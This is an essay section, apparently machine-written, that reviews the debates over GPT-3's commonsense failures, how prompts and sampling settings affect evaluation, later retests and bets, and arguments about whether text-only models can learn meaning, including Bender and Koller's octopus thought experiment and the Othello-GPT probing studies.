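Marcus and Davis warned against reading GPT-3's 71 successes in 157 runs as a 45% success rate at everyday reasoning, calling the totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, and the list includes many near-duplicates. They had also tried their prompts first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a reasonable reply, without keeping a record of them.

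An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that GPT-3 always answers 800 out of 1,000 prompts correctly and answers the other 200 correctly half the time. Its true accuracy is

$$\frac{800+0.5\times200}{1{,}000}=90\%$$

Now suppose a critic first tries all 1,000 on a similar system, which gets the same 800 right and, by luck, about 100 of the rest. The critic drops those 900 and gives GPT-3 the remaining 100. GPT-3 gets about half of them right, so its measured accuracy is about 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

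The real screening may have been less severe than this. AI Dungeon's maker, Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), said that GPT-2 wrote the game's first reply to any custom prompt, to stop people using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. If Marcus and Davis judged prompts by the first reply, they were partly screening out prompts that GPT-2 could handle. If the weaker system in the invented example gets only 500 of the easy prompts right and none of the hard ones, the critic is left with 500 prompts, and GPT-3 gets 400 of them right, or 80%. The screening still makes GPT-3 look worse than it is, but by much less. Without knowing how many prompts Marcus and Davis dropped, nobody can calculate the true figure from their 45%.

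Some of the critics' verdicts were also debatable. They marked as wrong a continuation in which a diner without a spoon asks to share a neighbour's, on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant, but accepted one in which GPT-3 called a 12-inch box too small for an eight-inch plate and then recommended filling the empty space with packing material.

Estimating a failure rate requires a fair sample of prompts, but a single example is enough to show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake. Marcus and Davis had dozens of examples, and their conclusion that GPT-3's advice couldn't be trusted doesn't depend on how many prompts it failed.

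### Can a wrong answer show that knowledge is missing?

Their further claim, that GPT-3 had no grasp of what its words were about, is harder to establish from wrong answers. Branwen, who had spent weeks in the summer of 2020 getting GPT-3 to write poems and parodies, argued that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model may fail because the prompt is unclear, the prompt has too few examples or the settings are bad, so Branwen cared about whether any prompt worked. He compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test, which, like nostalgebraist's maths exam, is easy to fail but hard to ace by accident.

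The settings alone can hide an answer. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how the program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. If the model gives token $i$ a probability $p_i$, the program picks it with probability

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Suppose GPT-3 assigns a bad continuation a probability of 55% and a good one 45%. At a temperature of zero, it produces the bad one every time. At 0.7, the temperature of Summers-Stay's other runs, it produces the good one about 43% of the time. A run at zero therefore can't distinguish a near tie from a case in which the good continuation has almost no chance.

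GPT-3 could give a wrong answer and then correct it. One AI Dungeon player cast it as Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies were on three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3, as Hawking, answered eight. It then also wrote the player's next line, in which the player objected that the answer was three.

The best-known dispute of this kind was about nonsense questions. Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* used OpenAI's standard question-answering prompt, which contains five sensible questions with correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio and that a giraffe has two eyes. But it also answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't know how to say that a question was nonsense or that it didn't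 know the answer.

He also noted that another prompt might change this, and Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon found one. Cammarata's prompt described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a larger test of the idea, with more examples in the prompt, in which GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

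Lacker's original results didn't show that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense. Every question in his prompt had a proper answer, so a model that predicts text could be expected to answer the next question the same way, even if it was nonsense.

The new prompt worked, but not entirely for the right reasons. At first GPT-3 labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, apparently because both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Including two sensible "how" questions in the prompt fixed this. GPT-3 also labeled "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" as nonsense. That question shares words with one of the nonsense examples, and the mistake isn't counted in the 36.

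Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He wrote a prompt that let it reply with an answer, "I don't know" or "yo be real". GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis thought it did better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, but not reliably. His test had only about two dozen questions, but the replies fit his suspicion well.

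### When a right answer proves little

Branwen's rule also needs a limit on the other side, because a model can be right by luck. If a guess has probability $g$ of being right and someone tries $k$ different wordings, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-g)^k$$

A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a 97% chance of being right at least once across five wordings. If only one guess in 1,000 would be right, the chance is 0.5%. A single success is therefore strong evidence of ability when the answer is working computer code, but very weak evidence when the answer is yes or no.

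Marcus and Davis knew that defenders of GPT-3 would reword the prompts, so they reworded the grape juice story themselves. They introduced it as a question about which mixtures are dangerous and offered two answers, and GPT-3 correctly answered "safe". This is poor evidence that GPT-3 had learned anything about grape juice, because random guessing would be right half the time.

Failures must still count as evidence under the rule, or no test could ever show that a model such as GPT-3 lacked an ability. Suppose that a model with a certain ability would succeed on a reasonable prompt 60% of the time. If its results on ten very different prompts were independent, it would fail all ten only about once in 10,000 tries. In practice, prompts resemble each other and tend to fail together, so ten failures are weaker evidence than that, but each serious attempt that fails still adds to the evidence.

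Marcus and Davis answered the rewording argument by pointing out that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, which is a stronger objection than the grape juice example itself. Only someone who already knows that grape juice is harmless can keep changing the prompt until GPT-3 gives the correct answer. On this view, the mistakes showed that GPT-3 is unreliable, and a list of prompts that work doesn't change that.

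I think both arguments succeed, about different things.

Marcus and Davis were asking whether a person could depend on GPT-3, so the failures matter even if a better prompt would have avoided them. They matter less to Branwen's question, which was what GPT-3 was capable of, because one convincing success is enough to outweigh many failures there.

### Retesting the same prompts

In June 2022 the argument turned to whether such mistakes would last. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence, and a bigger model soon does them. Critics then find slightly harder tasks, and the cycle repeats.

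Alexander tested this on a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they were marked. He then tried the six examples from "GPT-3, Bloviator" and gave it 4.5 out of 6. Its answers now included taking the legs off the dining table, and it correctly answered that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were still there. It still answered that a lawyer should wear a bathing suit to court, but added that this would normally be inappropriate.

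He also thought that some of the supposed mistakes were good predictions of ordinary writing. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". People from New Jersey rarely say they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess. When Alexander asked what such a person's first language most likely was, GPT-3 chose English.

Davis and Marcus objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. In the invented example, GPT-3 fails about 50 of the 100 prompts that survive the screening. Someone who retested the same model on those 50 would see about 25 right answers and might mistake them for progress.

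Davis and Marcus therefore reran almost the whole set on the newer version.

| Date | Runs | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The rise of five points has a standard error of about seven, so it could easily be chance. The newer version also got a question wrong that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, it answered five instead of seven.

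Davis and Marcus found an improvement that the tally doesn't show. The newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, such as sawing a door in half, and mostly stuck to the subject. They marked strictly, failing a sensible reply about soup because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. A model can improve a great deal without scoring any higher under such strict marking.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus (2022) accepted that the models had probably become more likely to answer any given prompt correctly. But he argued that the general problems remained, because the models still had no working picture of the world. He offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

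That would have been a poor test of the disagreement. A model that fails one prompt in 100 will still give about five bad answers to someone who tries 500, so Marcus could have won against a very reliable model. Alexander's test instead favored the model, because old examples can only get easier to pass once everyone knows them.

Alexander's argument was about the effect of size, which his retest also did not isolate. Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, so some of the improvement may have come from its training on human judgements.

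### Did OpenAI patch the answers by hand?

The economist Gary Smith had a more suspicious explanation for the improvement. In January 2022 he asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. He got two answers that it was safe, one that it wasn't, and one question about whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more in March, he got the same sensible warning both times. Other answers seemed to improve overnight. One day GPT-3 gave no definite answer on whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and the next day it chose the match. When Smith changed the options to a box or a match, it again gave no definite answer.

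Smith knew that about 40 contractors had helped OpenAI train InstructGPT, and he inferred that they were correcting bad answers as he published them. OpenAI denied employing anyone to edit the model's answers, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. Chance is enough to explain why the answers changed overnight. Someone else asked GPT-3 the campfire question several times in a row and got "A match" on one attempt and the answer that either would do on another.

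The broader worry is still reasonable, because once critics publish a prompt, it can end up in the training data of later models along with the right answer. When Alexander retried the GPT-2 prompts, he guarded against this by testing a similar question alongside each one, and he found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

In 2022, Alexander made a $100 bet about AI-generated pictures with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would require a real internal model of the world.

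They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one image for three of the five prompts. He recounts the outcome in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
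| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Branwen |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, after three months, because he judged that Imagen had got three prompts right. His readers objected, and graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI counted only one. After the full three years, Branwen, whom both sides had accepted as referee, agreed that Alexander had won.

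In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image generators had mastered the skill it was meant to test. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed. It failed all four attempts to draw a scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander had also found a failure, on a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder.

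Memorised prompts can't explain all of the progress. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a new nightclub scene of a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. His failed prompt asked for unusual bodies as well as a correct arrangement, so it was harder than anything in the bet. Vitor's prediction was wrong, at least about prompts as hard as those in the bet. Marcus's latest prediction is that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, so it remains open for another year.

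The bet is weaker evidence about GPT-3's mistakes with text. It also didn't test the effect of model size alone, because its terms allowed any kind of improvement.

### Changing the numbers

Changing a question is a better way to find out whether a model has learned a method or only a familiar question. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from a well-known school arithmetic set into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, although the strongest lost very little.

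Irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking some on each of three days, and the altered version mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The models could clearly add, but they also seem to have learned to use every number in the question, which works on most school problems.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised steadily. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is seven moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size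 their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included the method.

Alex Lawsen replied that some of the larger puzzles needed more text than the models were allowed to write, and that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. Models that failed to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi could write a short program that listed them correctly. Longer lists are also more likely to contain a mistake, for the reason janus gave about tasks with many steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will get all 1,023 right only 36% of the time.

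A model that fails on ten disks may therefore still know the method, but the failure is good evidence that it can't be trusted to carry out 1,000 steps without a tool or a check. Marcus and Davis had found similar unreliability on much simpler tasks.

By late 2026 language models were solving open research problems in mathematics. This is stronger evidence than solving any altered school problem that they can do more than repeat familiar answers, because an open problem has no known solution that a model could have memorised or a developer could have patched in. But it doesn't show how often the same models get easy questions wrong. Companies publicise the problems their models solve, just as Marcus and Davis published the prompts GPT-3 failed, and neither kind of list gives an error rate.

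## Can a model trained only on text understand what it says?

A model trained only on text can learn a lot about the world the text describes, including things that no sentence states. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on what meaning is. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They presented the paper in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI described GPT-3, and took their examples from BERT and GPT-2. Later experiments have weakened part of their case, and developers no longer train the leading models on text alone.

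### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate. "Open the window!", for instance, expresses a wish about a real window. They write the relation as a set of pairs:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

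Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the link.
4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

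Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn grammar and which words are similar. They called this a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

Brown and colleagues had already listed a milder version of the problem among GPT-3's limitations. GPT-3 had no experience of video or physical interaction, so it lacked a lot of context about the world, and they suggested adding images to its training. They saw this as a practical weakness, whereas Bender and Koller thought no amount of text could make up for it.

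### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and answers A himself.

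Small talk is easy for the octopus, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build one. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said after similar messages, and A may be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here, because it has to connect words with real things to solve this new problem.

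The catapult example illustrates their point better than the bear example does. A finds the reply meaningful because she assumes somebody meant something by it, so a successful conversation doesn't show that both sides understood it.

Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reviewed the debate and quoted from a conference chat in which Bender and Koller answered questions. Bender wrote that the point was really what was missing from the octopus's input, rather than whether the octopus could fool A, so Michael called the story illustrative rather than diagnostic. Branwen had tried the bear prompt on GPT-3 and, with some coaxing, got reasonable advice. Michael thought this missed the point, since GPT-3 had almost certainly been trained on advice about wild animals and could reproduce it.

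### What if the model never made a mistake?

None of the three premises is about mistakes, so the argument differs from Marcus and Davis's complaint about grape juice, which a better model could answer by getting the story right. Even if a text-only model never gave a wrong answer, its training data would still contain only expressions, and the conclusion would still follow from the premises.

Bender and Koller considered systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without seeing any translations. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

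But they also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, a prediction that a flawless model would refute. The philosopher John Searle had made no such prediction in his Chinese room argument of 1980, which imagines someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rules. Bender and Koller doubted that a system could learn to answer perfectly from text alone. People always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

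"Climbing towards NLU" argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, citing GPT-2, which had completed "Three plus five equals" with answers such as seven, six and ten. By the time the paper was presented, GPT-3 could already add small numbers when given examples in its prompt, without having memorised the answers. A model that learns a general method doesn't need to memorise an infinite list of replies. But the paper predicted only that some test would reveal a model's lack of understanding. It didn't specify which test, so no single success can refute the prediction.

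### Does meaning have to lie outside language?

The first premise depends partly on how meaning is defined. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this distinction to the octopus. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations are meaningless unless they acquire reference indirectly, but if meaning also includes sense, they may carry some meaning.

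A model can learn from text that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and contain a sweet liquid. Someone who has never seen a coconut may know no more than this, and we would still say they understand the word. But that person has seen other trees and drunk other liquids, while the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has encountered nothing that the two speakers, A and B, talk about. Bender and Koller replied to such objections that relations among expressions, however deep, leave out the main function of language, which is to convey intents.

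Another way around the premise is to hold that a representation can be about something partly because the two share a structure. A street map, for example, represents a town partly because its lines are arranged like the streets. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus story is most forceful if only causal contact with things can make a representation be about them. If a matching structure can do this too, a text-only model might represent coconuts. But a map of a few square blocks fits thousands of towns equally well, so something besides structure has to determine which town it represents.

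### How much grounding is enough?

Grounding is the connection between words and the things they stand for. Michael mainly objects to the third premise, that text contains too little information to recover this connection. Statistical methods often recover variables that don't appear in the data, so meaning isn't necessarily impossible to learn just because it is absent from the data.

Michael extended the story to colour words. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what any of these words refer to. It then swims ashore, and A shows it an example of each extreme. After these six demonstrations, it can correctly use "lavender" and every other colour word it has read. Michael concluded that the octopus learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and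 partly on land.

Bender agreed in the chat that a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way. She added that she wasn't claiming this was easy or that such systems existed. Even so, her point makes the third premise much weaker, because the essential part of meaning that text may lack could be small.

Computer code may itself contain some of the information a model needs to learn what the code means. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and asked to run a program. They thought this plainly impossible. Colleagues pointed out that published code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. If a file contains `assertEquals(f(3),` then the next token is usually the value of `f(3)`, and a model has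 to work out what `f` does to predict that value reliably.

Bender and Koller accepted that unit tests provide partial grounding, but said that developers would have to equip the model to identify and interpret them. Michael replied that a unit test is just more text to predict and that its pattern is easy to spot. His argument is stronger, because a language model trains on those tokens like any others. He acknowledged that a model might learn programmers' habits instead of the rules of Java, because programmers choose what to test. Code is also an unusually favourable case, since text can include a program's output but not a physical object such as a coconut.

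Bender and Koller also cited research on children. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from television or radio. These findings suggest that interaction matters, but they are poor evidence about text, because television shows pictures too. The findings are also about children, and a model trained on 300 billion tokens may not need to learn as they do.

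### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about the cost of training large models, the biases in their data and the harm that biased text can do. Those claims don't depend on whether models understand anything, because a model that understood language would still use electricity and could still repeat stereotypes.

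The paper gives two reasons to think that language models' high benchmark scores don't reflect understanding. The first is Bender and Koller's argument. The second is that scores fall when researchers remove misleading cues from the tests, as happened with BERT. This second reason depends on models making mistakes, so it becomes weaker as they improve.

The paper adds an explanation of why people see understanding where there may be none. When people read, they automatically form a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even if there is no writer. The paper describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. This explanation develops the point about the catapult and is a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof of understanding.

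Bender, Gebru and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that no text generated by a language model is grounded in "any model of the world". Their reason was that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that the model has communicative intent, but a system could still build a model of the world because doing so helps it predict text. Researchers can test for this by examining the system's internals.

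### An Othello board that nobody described

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million random games. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

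The trained model's first choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small separate classifiers, to work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network, so the information came mostly from training.

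A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe read one square differently. If the model used its internal board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 moves wrongly included or omitted, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The intervention also worked on positions that can't occur in a real game, where the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

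In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found a simpler description of the board. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With this description, they could control the model's moves by adding and subtracting lists of numbers.

The model, known as Othello-GPT, is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that predicting sequences can't produce a model of the process that generates them. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because the board position follows from the list of moves by fixed rules and so is arguably still a pattern in the form, and because nothing connects the model to a physical board.

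Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. They trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy at matching internal representations to the board without any paired examples. But the alignment method they describe maps one model's activations onto another's, which is better evidence that the models learn a shared structure than that any of them refers to something outside the game. Even after training on the full set of random games, the models made illegal moves 3% to 6% of the time when predicting two moves, compared with less than 0.1% when predicting one.

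### Good predictions without gravity

A model can also predict well without finding the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws, but its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems.

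Vafa and colleagues also tested what models trained on Othello carry over to a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a small number of labelled games. Let $\phi(x)$ be the position that a list of moves $x$ leads to, and $m(x)$ the label that the model then predicts. Over many random labellings, they measured

$$R=\Pr[m(x)=m(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')],\qquad D=\Pr[m(x)\neq m(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')]$$

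A model that bases its answers on positions should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, so $R$ should be close to 1. It should also treat different positions separately, so $D$ should be about one half, because the labels are random. The tested models tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because the original training rewarded only legal moves. A model could use a board to find those moves without using that board when it learned something else.

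Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. With a long context window, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces.

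Learning to predict can lead a model to the underlying law, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the model has found it. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for when they chose these changes, but nobody has an equally short list of laws for everything people write about.

### A map of fruit

Evidence from models trained on ordinary language is more directly relevant to GPT-3. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that activations in Meta's Llama-2 encode where places are and when events happened, and that a linear probe can recover this information. A model can learn where a city is without being given its coordinates, because the training text contains many clues about which places are near each other.

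In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such maps. They assigned fruits to the points of a grid and gave a model a list of 48 to 80 fruits, produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. The model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. The same list would fit a rotated or reflected grid, so it can't show which direction counts as right. The prompt therefore also included a few solved pairs, a small version of Michael's toehold.

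Lepori and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that models fail at this task even when their activations contain the map. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 complete demonstrations in the prompt, each with the fruits arranged differently, and accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. In the models they probed, the map was about equally easy to read from the activations with or without the demonstrations. But removing it hurt performance more when the demonstrations were there, so the demonstrations had led the model to make more use of a map it already had.

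*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that information a probe can read may play little part in what the model does. It adds that a match between a model's activations and some feature of the world doesn't prove that the model represents that feature. *Agentic Large Language Models* rates the evidence for world models as growing in all three categories it considers: behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms. It calls the behavioural evidence for linguistic understanding extensive but the evidence about mechanisms sparse.

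The structure models learn from text also resembles the structure other models learn from pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can turn a language model's representations of words into those of a separately trained vision model, accurately enough to find the right visual concept. This suggests that "coconut" could have much the same place among the octopus's words as coconuts have among the things A sees. He would still need some information to match his words to those things, though perhaps only a little.

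### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller used "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text. They accepted that photographs, records of successful conversations or labelled reading tests could let a system learn some meaning. Their argument therefore applies to GPT-3 but not to the leading models of 2026, which developers also train on images, human feedback and the results of using tools. These newer models may still not understand language, but this argument can't show that.

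Tool use gives a model the evidence that was missing from the Java example. The model can write a program, run it and see directly what the code does, then try another input if it is unsure. Reading alone doesn't allow such experiments. Michael thought the octopus might need them to learn what causes what, however long it listened.

The effect of human feedback is more disputed. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the central one is reference, the link between a representation and the thing it is about. They think some models trained on feedback already have this link because their history connects them to the world in the right way, and that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This is plausible when people check answers against the facts, since training then strengthens the parts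 of the model that track those facts. But if people reward answers that merely look right, training can instead make the model better at producing plausible replies without tracking the facts.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view, that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected the words to things, and the model only reuses the results. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly treats any reference in a language model as derived from human practice. But people borrow reference too. We can talk about Julius Caesar only because of what other people said and wrote, so borrowing reference doesn't by itself rule out understanding. A person who talks about Caesar has something to communicate, though, and it is harder to say whether a model does.

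Michael drew a more practical lesson from Bender and Koller. A model trained on text stores what people commonly claim, which overlaps with what is true but isn't the same, and next-word prediction doesn't favor claims because they are true. Developers who want true answers have to train the model to distinguish what is true from what is commonly claimed, and they can do so only for questions whose answers somebody can check.

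## Was GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence?

GPT-3 fell far short of general intelligence by any definition that sets the bar at human ability. It was still a step in that direction, at least in the sense that developers in 2026 start building their best models the same way, by training a network to predict text. Whether those newer models have reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, depends heavily on the definition. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of AGI is meaningless.

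### What people said in 2020

Even GPT-3's admirers rarely called it generally intelligent. One reader came close in a comment on nostalgebraist's post about the paper, calling GPT-3 "the first ever proto-AGI" and comparing it to a child who had just reached primary school.

The philosopher David Chalmers was more careful in his essay for *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, which the website Daily Nous published in July 2020. Chalmers granted that GPT-3 contained no major new technology, but he thought it was "showing hints of general intelligence". A single program could hold a conversation, write computer code and play chess and Go, though not very well, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples.

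Chalmers gave the example of letter puzzles such as "If 'abc' becomes 'abd', what does 'iijjkk' become?" When he was a student, his colleague Melanie Mitchell spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve them. Mitchell tried the puzzles on GPT-3 in 2020, and it gave reasonable answers such as "iijjll". It wasn't as good as Copycat, but nobody had designed or fine-tuned it for these puzzles.

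Chalmers said GPT-3 suggested a "mindless path" to AGI. Its training only analyses the statistics of language, but he thought doing this really well requires some of the abilities that make up general intelligence. He still expected human-level AGI to be decades away.

MIT Technology Review also used the word "mindless" that month, in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, but applied it to the model rather than its training. The article credited GPT-3's versatility to excellent engineering and compared its output to a scrapbook of text from the internet. It also quoted Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." Altman thought AI would change the world and called GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse", so he denied that it was close to general intelligence but not that it was a step in that direction.

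Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI and also wrote for the Daily Nous collection, took a similar position. She wrote that GPT-3 was not "some kind of human-level AI" and was far from human level on most tasks. She compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and GPT-3 to a student who wanders into a series of exams, reads the instructions and a few sample questions, and does fairly well in many of them.

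Marcus and Davis asked whether GPT-3 was an important step towards general intelligence and answered, "We doubt it." The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and dismissed the idea that it was the beginning of general AI as "uninformed science fiction". In *Imitating Imitation*, Blunt quotes this verdict and argues that all three tests had significant flaws.

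In October 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models, as Futurism's *Fatal Error* reported. He compared scaling them up to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes, which might break altitude records without bringing a moon landing any closer.

LeCun's comparison with aeroplanes assumes what he needed to show. Aeroplanes can't reach the moon because their wings and engines need air, but his short post didn't identify anything that would similarly stop language models from reaching general intelligence. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) describes his evidence, a set of medical tests by the company Nabla. GPT-3 could help with simple administration, but it overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline when booking an appointment, and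 some of its mental health advice was reckless. These failures are good reasons to keep GPT-3 out of clinics, but they are little evidence of what a later model could do.

### A cake and its cherry

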